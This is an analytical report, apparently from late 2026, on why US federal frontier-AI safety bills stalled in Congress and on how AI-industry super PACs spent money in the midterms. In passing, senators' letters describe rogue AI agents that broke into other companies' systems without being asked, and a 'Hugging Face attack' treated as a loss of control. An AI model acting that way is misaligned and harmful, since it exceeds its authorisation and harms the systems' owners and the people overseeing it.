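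The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties that grow with the size of the company. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The June draft counted only revenue, so it could have missed a company that had raised billions but sold little.

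The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats precautions as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus recommended a similar test, borrowed from drug regulation, to senators in 2023, but it is much harder to apply to AI. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at one in fifty the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. Drug regulators can run trials to measure a drug's risks, but nobody has a comparable method for a disaster that has never happened.

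The bill is stronger than California's SB 53 in several ways. A loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have qualified if the models were large enough. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to prison.

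No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other route. If the administration again forced models offline, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June, and cited an imminent catastrophe, the FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and a hearing. The bill therefore gives the government a new power and limits one it had improvised, which may explain how the bill attracted sponsors who distrust regulators.

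The bill's weakest point may be its computing threshold of 10^26 operations, which an official could raise by regulation but not lower. The drafters apparently expected frontier models to keep getting bigger. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold, so the bill would not treat them as frontier models.

Enforcement would also depend on the commerce secretary, who serves a president who called the danger a hoax. The secretary alone would decide whether to issue an emergency order. A licensed assessor who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours, but couldn't make the secretary act.

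### What the states would lose

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called its preemption a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. The bill introduced in July drops the time limit but covers fewer subjects. Under it, states could not impose new duties on developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports.

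Those are the main subjects of the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, and Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at those laws. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and nuisance, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect children. On a plain reading, they could also require a shutdown switch or a duty of care, since neither is on the list, though a company would probably challenge such a requirement in court.

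The sponsors argue that developers would get a single standard and the public would get a stronger one. The timing weakens this argument, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their plans and commission their first audits. Californians could lose their state's rules up to a year before the federal replacements applied.

The changes won over some critics. LawAI, a legal research group, had opposed the June draft but wrote that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the July bill. According to Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" but admitted that it wasn't perfect.

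The FRONTIER Act stalled in House committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and no action after that. In August, one of its sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a markup in September and for new language on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). But in September the chair of Energy and Commerce said the bill would no longer advance, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

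The House Science Committee did approve one related bill on June 25, Obernolte's proposal to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the testing office the legal basis it has lacked since 2023, but it would place no safety duty on developers.

### Nineteen days in the Senate

The Senate talks had better prospects because of who was in them. Thune sets the Senate's schedule and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, so together they could give a bill a markup and a floor vote. Klobuchar could bring Democratic support. She and Thune had also worked together on an AI accountability bill that the committee approved in the previous Congress.

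On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, people following the talks called the bipartisan bill the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, and thought the senators might introduce it the next week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft. Klobuchar said that "we need to act now and not wait".

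The optimism lasted about a day. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had raised concerns on X, and on September 11 Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell was not one of the negotiators, though she had given them feedback. Leaving her out may have made a first draft easier, but it gave the committee's other Democrats a reason to withhold their support.

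On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the talks might still advance that week. The next day, Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup, but "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch that day, and several told Roll Call they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

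Other senators tried to bypass the talks. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their own bill. Their letter said that rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that industry-led testing was not enough (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16 for a kill switch that companies would control. The Lieu–Moran bill would instead let the government shut a model down (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Kennedy thought his narrow proposal was the only practical one. He said a broader bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

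By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

### What they disagreed about

The main dispute was over who decides whether a company has been careful enough. A duty of care lets Congress avoid writing technical rules that would soon be out of date. A developer must take reasonable steps, which are not defined in advance, and the commerce secretary can ask it to prove that it has. Supporters can point out that courts have applied the same standard to doctors and manufacturers for generations. Adding a power to block unsafe models would also let the secretary act before anyone was hurt.

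Critics, including Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups, feared the industry would police itself. The bill included a power to block models, but if the law requires no particular tests, companies choose the evidence and the secretary never has to ask for it. Courts can judge a doctor against the ordinary practice that other doctors agree on, but AI developers have very few agreed practices so far. Cantwell told the Senate on September 15 that she wanted strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards". Republicans answered that industry had to help write any standard, since most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work there.

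OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, although in 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill built around a duty of care. Its views may have changed as its models improved, as Chris Lehane suggested when he wrote of "a new chapter in AI capabilities". But the federal draft would also have freed it from state laws, which SB 1047 could not do. Anthropic's scepticism fits its public demand for compulsory outside tests, although a company that expected no bill to pass would have lost little by insisting on a strict one.

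The senators may also have had different dangers in mind. Cruz wrote on X that the legislation would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which come from people misusing a model. Hawley and Blumenthal were writing about agents that had broken into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to. If Cruz's description was complete, the Senate's leading bill would have left out the danger that had done most to start the discussion, as Mitt Romney's plan did in 2024.

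The other obstacle was preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Republicans who wanted a single national market saw it as the main reason to accept a federal duty. Cantwell opposed it if the federal standard was too weak. Bargaining was difficult because stronger duties would make preemption easier for Democrats to accept but lose Republican votes, while a broader override would attract Republicans but lose Democrats. Chip Roy's objection shows that some conservatives would not give up state powers in exchange for anything.

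### A blocked bill and a voluntary accord

Around the end of September, Democrats tried to pass the safety board bill without a committee vote, but the attempt failed because Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Mark Warner promised to keep trying, and that the Senate passed two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the IRS.

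Trump's June order already offers a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The safety board would have had 45 days for its review before release, and developers could not have refused. That compulsion matters much more than the extra fifteen days. Supporters of the board can argue that a company is most likely to refuse a voluntary review when it has something to hide. Cruz had attacked "prior approval" since 2025, and a compulsory review before release can become a requirement for approval if the reviewers are slow or the company is afraid to ignore them. Warner probably made his request to get a Republican to object in public, since he could hardly have expected all of them to stay silent.

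Speaker Johnson announced on September 15 that he and Trump were "summoning" the heads of AI companies to the White House. Companies signed the resulting voluntary accord there on September 29. A voluntary accord can start at once and can show which commitments are workable before Congress makes them law, as Thom Tillis had proposed. Scott Wiener similarly based a California bill on promises that companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023.

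An accord gives no official the power to inspect a model, hold back a release or fine a company for breaking its word. It can't bind a company that stays out, and a signatory under pressure from a competitor can leave. The companies said they needed a law to escape this situation. Other laws could fill part of the gap. If a developer copied its commitments into the safety plan that SB 53 requires, California could fine it for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their products. Both remedies apply only after a company has broken its promise, and a federal law that overrode SB 53 would end California's power to impose those fines.

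### Which obstacle would have been enough

Congress had too little time to pass a law before the election. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, Johnson had signalled that it would do nothing on AI before then, and the Senate needs several days to get even a popular bill past a filibuster. But lack of time doesn't explain why the senators couldn't agree on a text, or why nothing passed when they came back. Congress can move quickly when its leaders agree, as it did in March 2020, when it enacted a $2 trillion relief law about a week after Republican senators released a first version.

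Solender observes that big bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022. By then, the pandemic had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. No one is known to have died in the Hugging Face attack, and few voters could have said how it affected them.

Disagreement on substance was enough to stop the committee, and it is the reason Cruz gave. He could be expected to blame the other party, but Cantwell's public complaints and the scepticism of Anthropic and the safety groups support his explanation. Preemption was part of this disagreement, since dropping it would have satisfied many Democrats but left Cruz with little reason to continue.

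The 60-vote rule meant that disagreement could block a bill, though the rule alone would not have blocked one. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if they all agreed, they needed at least seven votes from the other side. If a simple majority had been enough, Thune could have passed a bill without Cantwell's approval. That bill would probably have been weaker, with broad preemption, and it is far from certain that 50 Republicans would have voted for any new duty on AI companies against Trump's wishes.

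A firm veto threat would also have been enough to stop a bill. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, on the annual defence bill. But nobody knows whether he would have vetoed a bill that gave him the preemption he had wanted for more than a year, and he had changed his mind before, signing the June order on testing two weeks after calling it off. His opposition probably did more harm earlier, by leaving Republican senators unwilling to make concessions for a bill he might veto.

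House leaders could also have stopped any Senate bill. The chair of House Energy and Commerce had already given up on a bill with three Republican sponsors, and nothing suggests he would have welcomed a stricter one from the Senate. Accounts of the autumn nevertheless focus on the Senate, where the negotiators talked to reporters.

The accord can't have caused the standstill, because Semafor published Cruz's and Klobuchar's remarks before five in the morning on the day the companies signed it. But senators had known for two weeks that a White House meeting was coming, and some may have waited to see what it produced. The accord probably had more effect afterwards, when it reduced the pressure on Congress, because members who wanted to do nothing could now say that the companies had agreed to act responsibly.

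Several of these obstacles would each have been enough to stop a bill, so removing any one of them would probably not have produced a law. In September the Senate did not yet have a text on which votes could be counted, though supporters of regulation sometimes talk as if it was only a few votes short.

### Did the proposed ban help the narrower bills?

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed much stricter limits than anyone in the Senate talks did. Their bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that this would criminalise AI that people already use. Ro Khanna published a plan between the Senate proposals and the Sanders-Casar bill, with certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

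No undecided Republican is known to have backed a narrower bill because Sanders and Casar proposed a ban, though in theory the ban might have made a safety plan and an audit look moderate. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were already describing it as a targeted bill for a handful of companies in July, before Sanders and Casar introduced the ban. The experiments on radical groups give no reason to expect that the ban would win over Republicans, since they found an effect of extreme tactics rather than extreme goals.

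There is slightly more evidence that talk of stopping AI gave opponents something easy to attack. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, although neither the Senate draft nor the FRONTIER Act contained one. He might have said the same without Sanders, because Amodei had just called for a slowdown. The Senate negotiators were arguing about testing and state law, which would have divided them even without talk of stopping AI.

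Trahan did not seem to fear the association. On September 15 she spoke at an event in Washington that also featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, and said her bill should "just be the start". This may have reassured progressives who disliked the bill's preemption, but it may also have worried Republicans who hoped no further legislation would follow. Casar later chose a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

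### The lame-duck session

The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Republicans will then lose their committee chairs, so December is their last chance to write preemption on their own terms. Democrats can expect a stronger bill if they wait, so they have less reason to accept one now.

As of early December, the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft does not appear to have been introduced or marked up in committee. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, have asked colleagues to use the annual defence bill to tighten limits on chip exports. Tighter limits might lengthen the American lead over China, but they would not require American developers to test anything.

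Most of the new work is preparation for next year. Obernolte and Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act. As Faisal describes it, the revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, and allow corrective orders when a developer leaves serious risks unaddressed. The July bill required a developer to reply in writing to its assessor's recommendations, but the sponsors' summary described no general duty to follow them. The revision would therefore fix a weakness that critics had found in the June draft.

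The outline would require outside evaluations for developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, while the July bill counted revenue over three years. A company that earned $2 billion a year and spent heavily on development would have needed an assessor under the July bill, but apparently would not need one under the outline.

On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their own outline, the SAFE AI Act. More than two dozen House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to look for common ground among the proposals. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members already previewing what the next Congress will do. A caucus can't mark up a bill or send it to the floor, so it is useful for showing leaders how many votes a bill has.

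Some members blame the committee system. Several committees in each chamber claim authority over AI, and according to reporting that Faisal summarises, their leaders compete for control and credit until bills stall. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI in September, with power to subpoena executives, their communications and their companies' finances. Ted Lieu has privately suggested a House version to Democratic leaders.

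A select committee could give members time to learn the subject and get documents that companies won't hand over, such as the logs OpenAI refused to publish. But most select committees can only investigate and recommend. Unless the chamber gave this one the power to write bills, its proposals would still go to Commerce and the other committees whose rivalry it was meant to avoid. Granting that power would require the chairs of those committees to vote to give up some of their own jurisdiction. Committee rivalry is also a convenient explanation for the stall, because blaming procedure is less embarrassing than admitting that the parties disagree about testing and state law.

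On November 19, John Hickenlooper wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader, asking them to put AI safety on the first day's agenda. He had taken Elon Musk's warning seriously in 2017, when he was governor of Colorado. New committee chairs could hold the markups their predecessors did not. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is expected to take over House Energy and Commerce, and the incoming Democratic leaders are more supportive of strong oversight. Their party will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

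## Election money and the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first election in which AI executives and investors spent heavily. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two rival networks, one that wants light federal rules in place of state laws and one that wants stronger safeguards.

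### The model from the crypto industry

A super PAC can keep an issue off the agenda without winning many races. A network with $100 million can afford to spend $8 million against each of about twelve candidates, which is too few to punish everyone who votes for a safety bill but enough to punish the few who write one and gather votes for it. Legislators who see this happen to a colleague may decide to work on something else, so spending on one race can influence many people. The effect is hard to measure because it consists largely of bills that legislators never introduce.

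The cryptocurrency industry built such a network, Fairshake, and used it in the 2024 elections. Most of the money came from the trading company Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047. Fairshake raised a huge fund, spent it against candidates who wanted strict rules, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties, as Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Its ads seldom mention cryptocurrency.

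Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It spent about $40 million on his race and, when he lost, announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brown might well have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in the same election, but the spending can still intimidate other senators if they believe it beat him. In July 2025 Congress enacted a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, that the crypto industry wanted, and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. Nobody knows how many of them agreed with the law and how many voted for it because they feared the industry's spending.

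### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, an AI network modeled on Fairshake. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's database of technology money in politics, says the two networks share a strategist. Leading the Future wants one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. It works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones.

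Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Brockman also co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 appeal for limits on superintelligence. He can support federal limits and oppose state ones without contradicting himself, but the network's largest single target was the co-author of a state safety law.

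In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but federal filings show $80.8 million for its super PACs over the whole election cycle. At least part of the difference could be money held by its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. The super PACs reported spending $37.6 million directly on 50 federal races. Their other spending included money for a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, as WYSU (2026) reported.

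### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, lead the opposing network, Public First. It started a few months after Leading the Future and has the same structure, with one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, above them. Both networks accept some federal rules, but they disagree mainly about whether Congress should override state laws before it has adequate safeguards to replace them.

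Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the use of the first donation for campaign ads, which many people had assumed it would fund. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election.

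The restriction matters less than it seems, because a group that has $40 million for education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action said in June that it had raised over $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By July it had given nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The group doesn't publish a list of its donors, so outsiders can't check whose money that was.

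Anthropic's staff could give to campaigns without such limits. Dario Amodei gave the Public First super PAC $1 million in May, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $2.2 million more from five of his employees. Critics suspect the network of promoting rules that suit Anthropic's business. David Sacks made the same accusation about Amodei's own proposals.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

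The networks fought hardest over a House seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up after more than thirty years. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for it as a Democrat. He lost the June 23 primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who led 39.1 to 35.0 percent in an early count.

News reports disagree about how much the AI groups spent there, mostly because they count different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest total, nearly $6 million more than Sledge's.

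| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | $8.2 million | Leading the Future, against Bores |
| Citation Needed | $13.2 million | Public First, for Bores |
| Stan | About $15 million | Public First, for Bores |
| Sledge | $21.3 million | Both networks |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | $8 million from Leading the Future and $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs |

Sledge's total matches the filings for the two networks. Rogelberg's also includes about $6 million from smaller groups that supported Bores. One of them, You Can Push Back, is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but works mainly on AI regulation. Stan's $15 million is harder to explain, but it may include spending on other candidates, since Public First spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats across the country.

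These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC with money from former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to promote Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. With that included, outside groups spent about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher. The race is therefore weak evidence of how $8 million of attacks would affect a legislator without rich allies.

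### A warning to others, or free publicity?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future was warning legislators that it would target anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to defend them. White made a similar point before the vote in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She doubted that one junior member could do much about AI regulation, and thought the winning side would use its victory to influence other candidates. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had wanted to make an example of him.

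Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attacks backfired. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noticed that the network did not celebrate when Bores lost.

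The early polling gives Calvin's account some support. In March a Public First poll put Bores on 20 percent, a point ahead of Lasher, when the group had spent only about $600,000 on him. But Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Leading the Future had a poll with a very different result, and each side had reason to publish the numbers that suited it. Bores's later rise also coincided with more than $12 million in further help from Public First, so no one can separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the money spent in response.

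Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so Leading the Future gained nothing if it wanted to keep the act's supporters out of Congress. He also favoured a moratorium on building data centres, and on election night he told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. But 34 legislators had co-sponsored the act, and the network spent its money opposing the one who had written it and pushed it through. That may discourage members from leading on a safety bill, though not from voting for one.

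A month after the primary, eight House members from both parties backed the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, which is some evidence that the threat was weak. But the Hugging Face attack had just given them a strong reason to act, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had less to fear than Bores did because their bill would override some state laws, which is Leading the Future's main goal. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. He campaigned openly against AI money and won his state Senate primary the same week Bores lost.

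### What the AI money achieved in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a first tally of twelve competitive races in which the crypto and AI super PACs had spent money. The side they backed lost nine of the races. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money came from crypto groups. Fairshake and its allies spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. The AI groups spent much less in these races. The table lists the races in the tally where they spent money.

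| Race | AI money | Crypto money listed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future | None | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | None | Collins lost |
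| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | $700,000 for Hinson | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), including an Alliance for a Better Future ad | None | Marshall lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Over $200,000 for Marques or against his opponent | Marques lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance | None | Buckhout lost |
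| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, from Public First | About $13.9 million for Ricketts or against his opponent | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary, from You Can Push Back | None | Rutinel won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation. The South Carolina figure is White's count from the day after the election. Newer filings raise it to $5.2 million, the most Leading the Future has spent on any candidate it supported.

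Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. White's work on Fairshake suggests that the networks may also have backed certain winners because a small donation earns goodwill and improves their record. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported in April that the AI industry's groups had won nearly all their races so far, but such a record means little unless safe seats are excluded.

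The swing to Democrats explains the November results better than Public First's description of them as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Half of Leading the Future's direct spending supported Republicans, in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas. The Republican whom Public First backed in Alabama also lost, as did most Republicans that either network supported in close races. Rich donors with no particular interest in AI fared just as badly, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*. The candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

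### Data centres, jobs or catastrophe

The clearest votes on AI in November were about data centres. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and the industry lost 40 (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. None of these complaints concerns what an AI model might do. The places that voted were not typical, since a town seldom votes on a data centre unless residents are already fighting one.

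Winning candidates made the same complaints. In Texas, James Talarico, who won the Senate seat, had called for an end to a sales-tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, wanted a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat an opponent she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, though its effect is difficult to separate from the nationwide swing against Republicans.

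Voters who were moved by catastrophic risk are harder to find. The best test was Michigan, where Abdul El-Sayed wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, but tied it explicitly to jobs and affordability. He also attacked Musk's support for his opponent, Mike Rogers. In September, Rogers had himself called for a slowdown, so voters who feared runaway AI had some reason to choose either man.

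Curi found that television and digital ads from the two main super PAC networks largely avoided AI. An American Mission ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", and the closest it came to AI policy was a mention of investing in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Political professionals apparently did not expect arguments about AI to win votes. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

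### What the election changes for safety bills

Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents, and Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A committee with a Democratic majority can issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's signature.

The election may have given legislators a reason to start with electricity costs when they write new laws. A bill that made data centres pay for their own power lines would respond to voters' concerns in November without requiring anyone to test a model. Supporters of safety rules could try to attach their proposals to it, since the same companies oppose both. But those companies could give way on electricity and fight the rest, as the White House did with child safety. A halt to data centre construction would at least slow the growth of computing power in the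 United States, but companies could still train dangerous models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

The Democratic gains also removed a possible Republican partner, Susan Collins, who helped lead the 2025 Senate amendment that killed the moratorium on state AI laws. Her Democratic successor, Troy Jackson, may support stricter rules than she did, but he can't provide the Republican support that a bipartisan bill needs.

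Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake, and the same should apply to Leading the Future, which imitated it. But most members of Congress hold safe seats, where the only election they can lose is a primary, and industry groups did better in primaries. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million supported winners. Bores, the only candidate Leading the Future spent millions to defeat, lost his primary. Leading the Future's three largest donors have already given $75 million, so they could easily refill the fund before the 2028 primaries.
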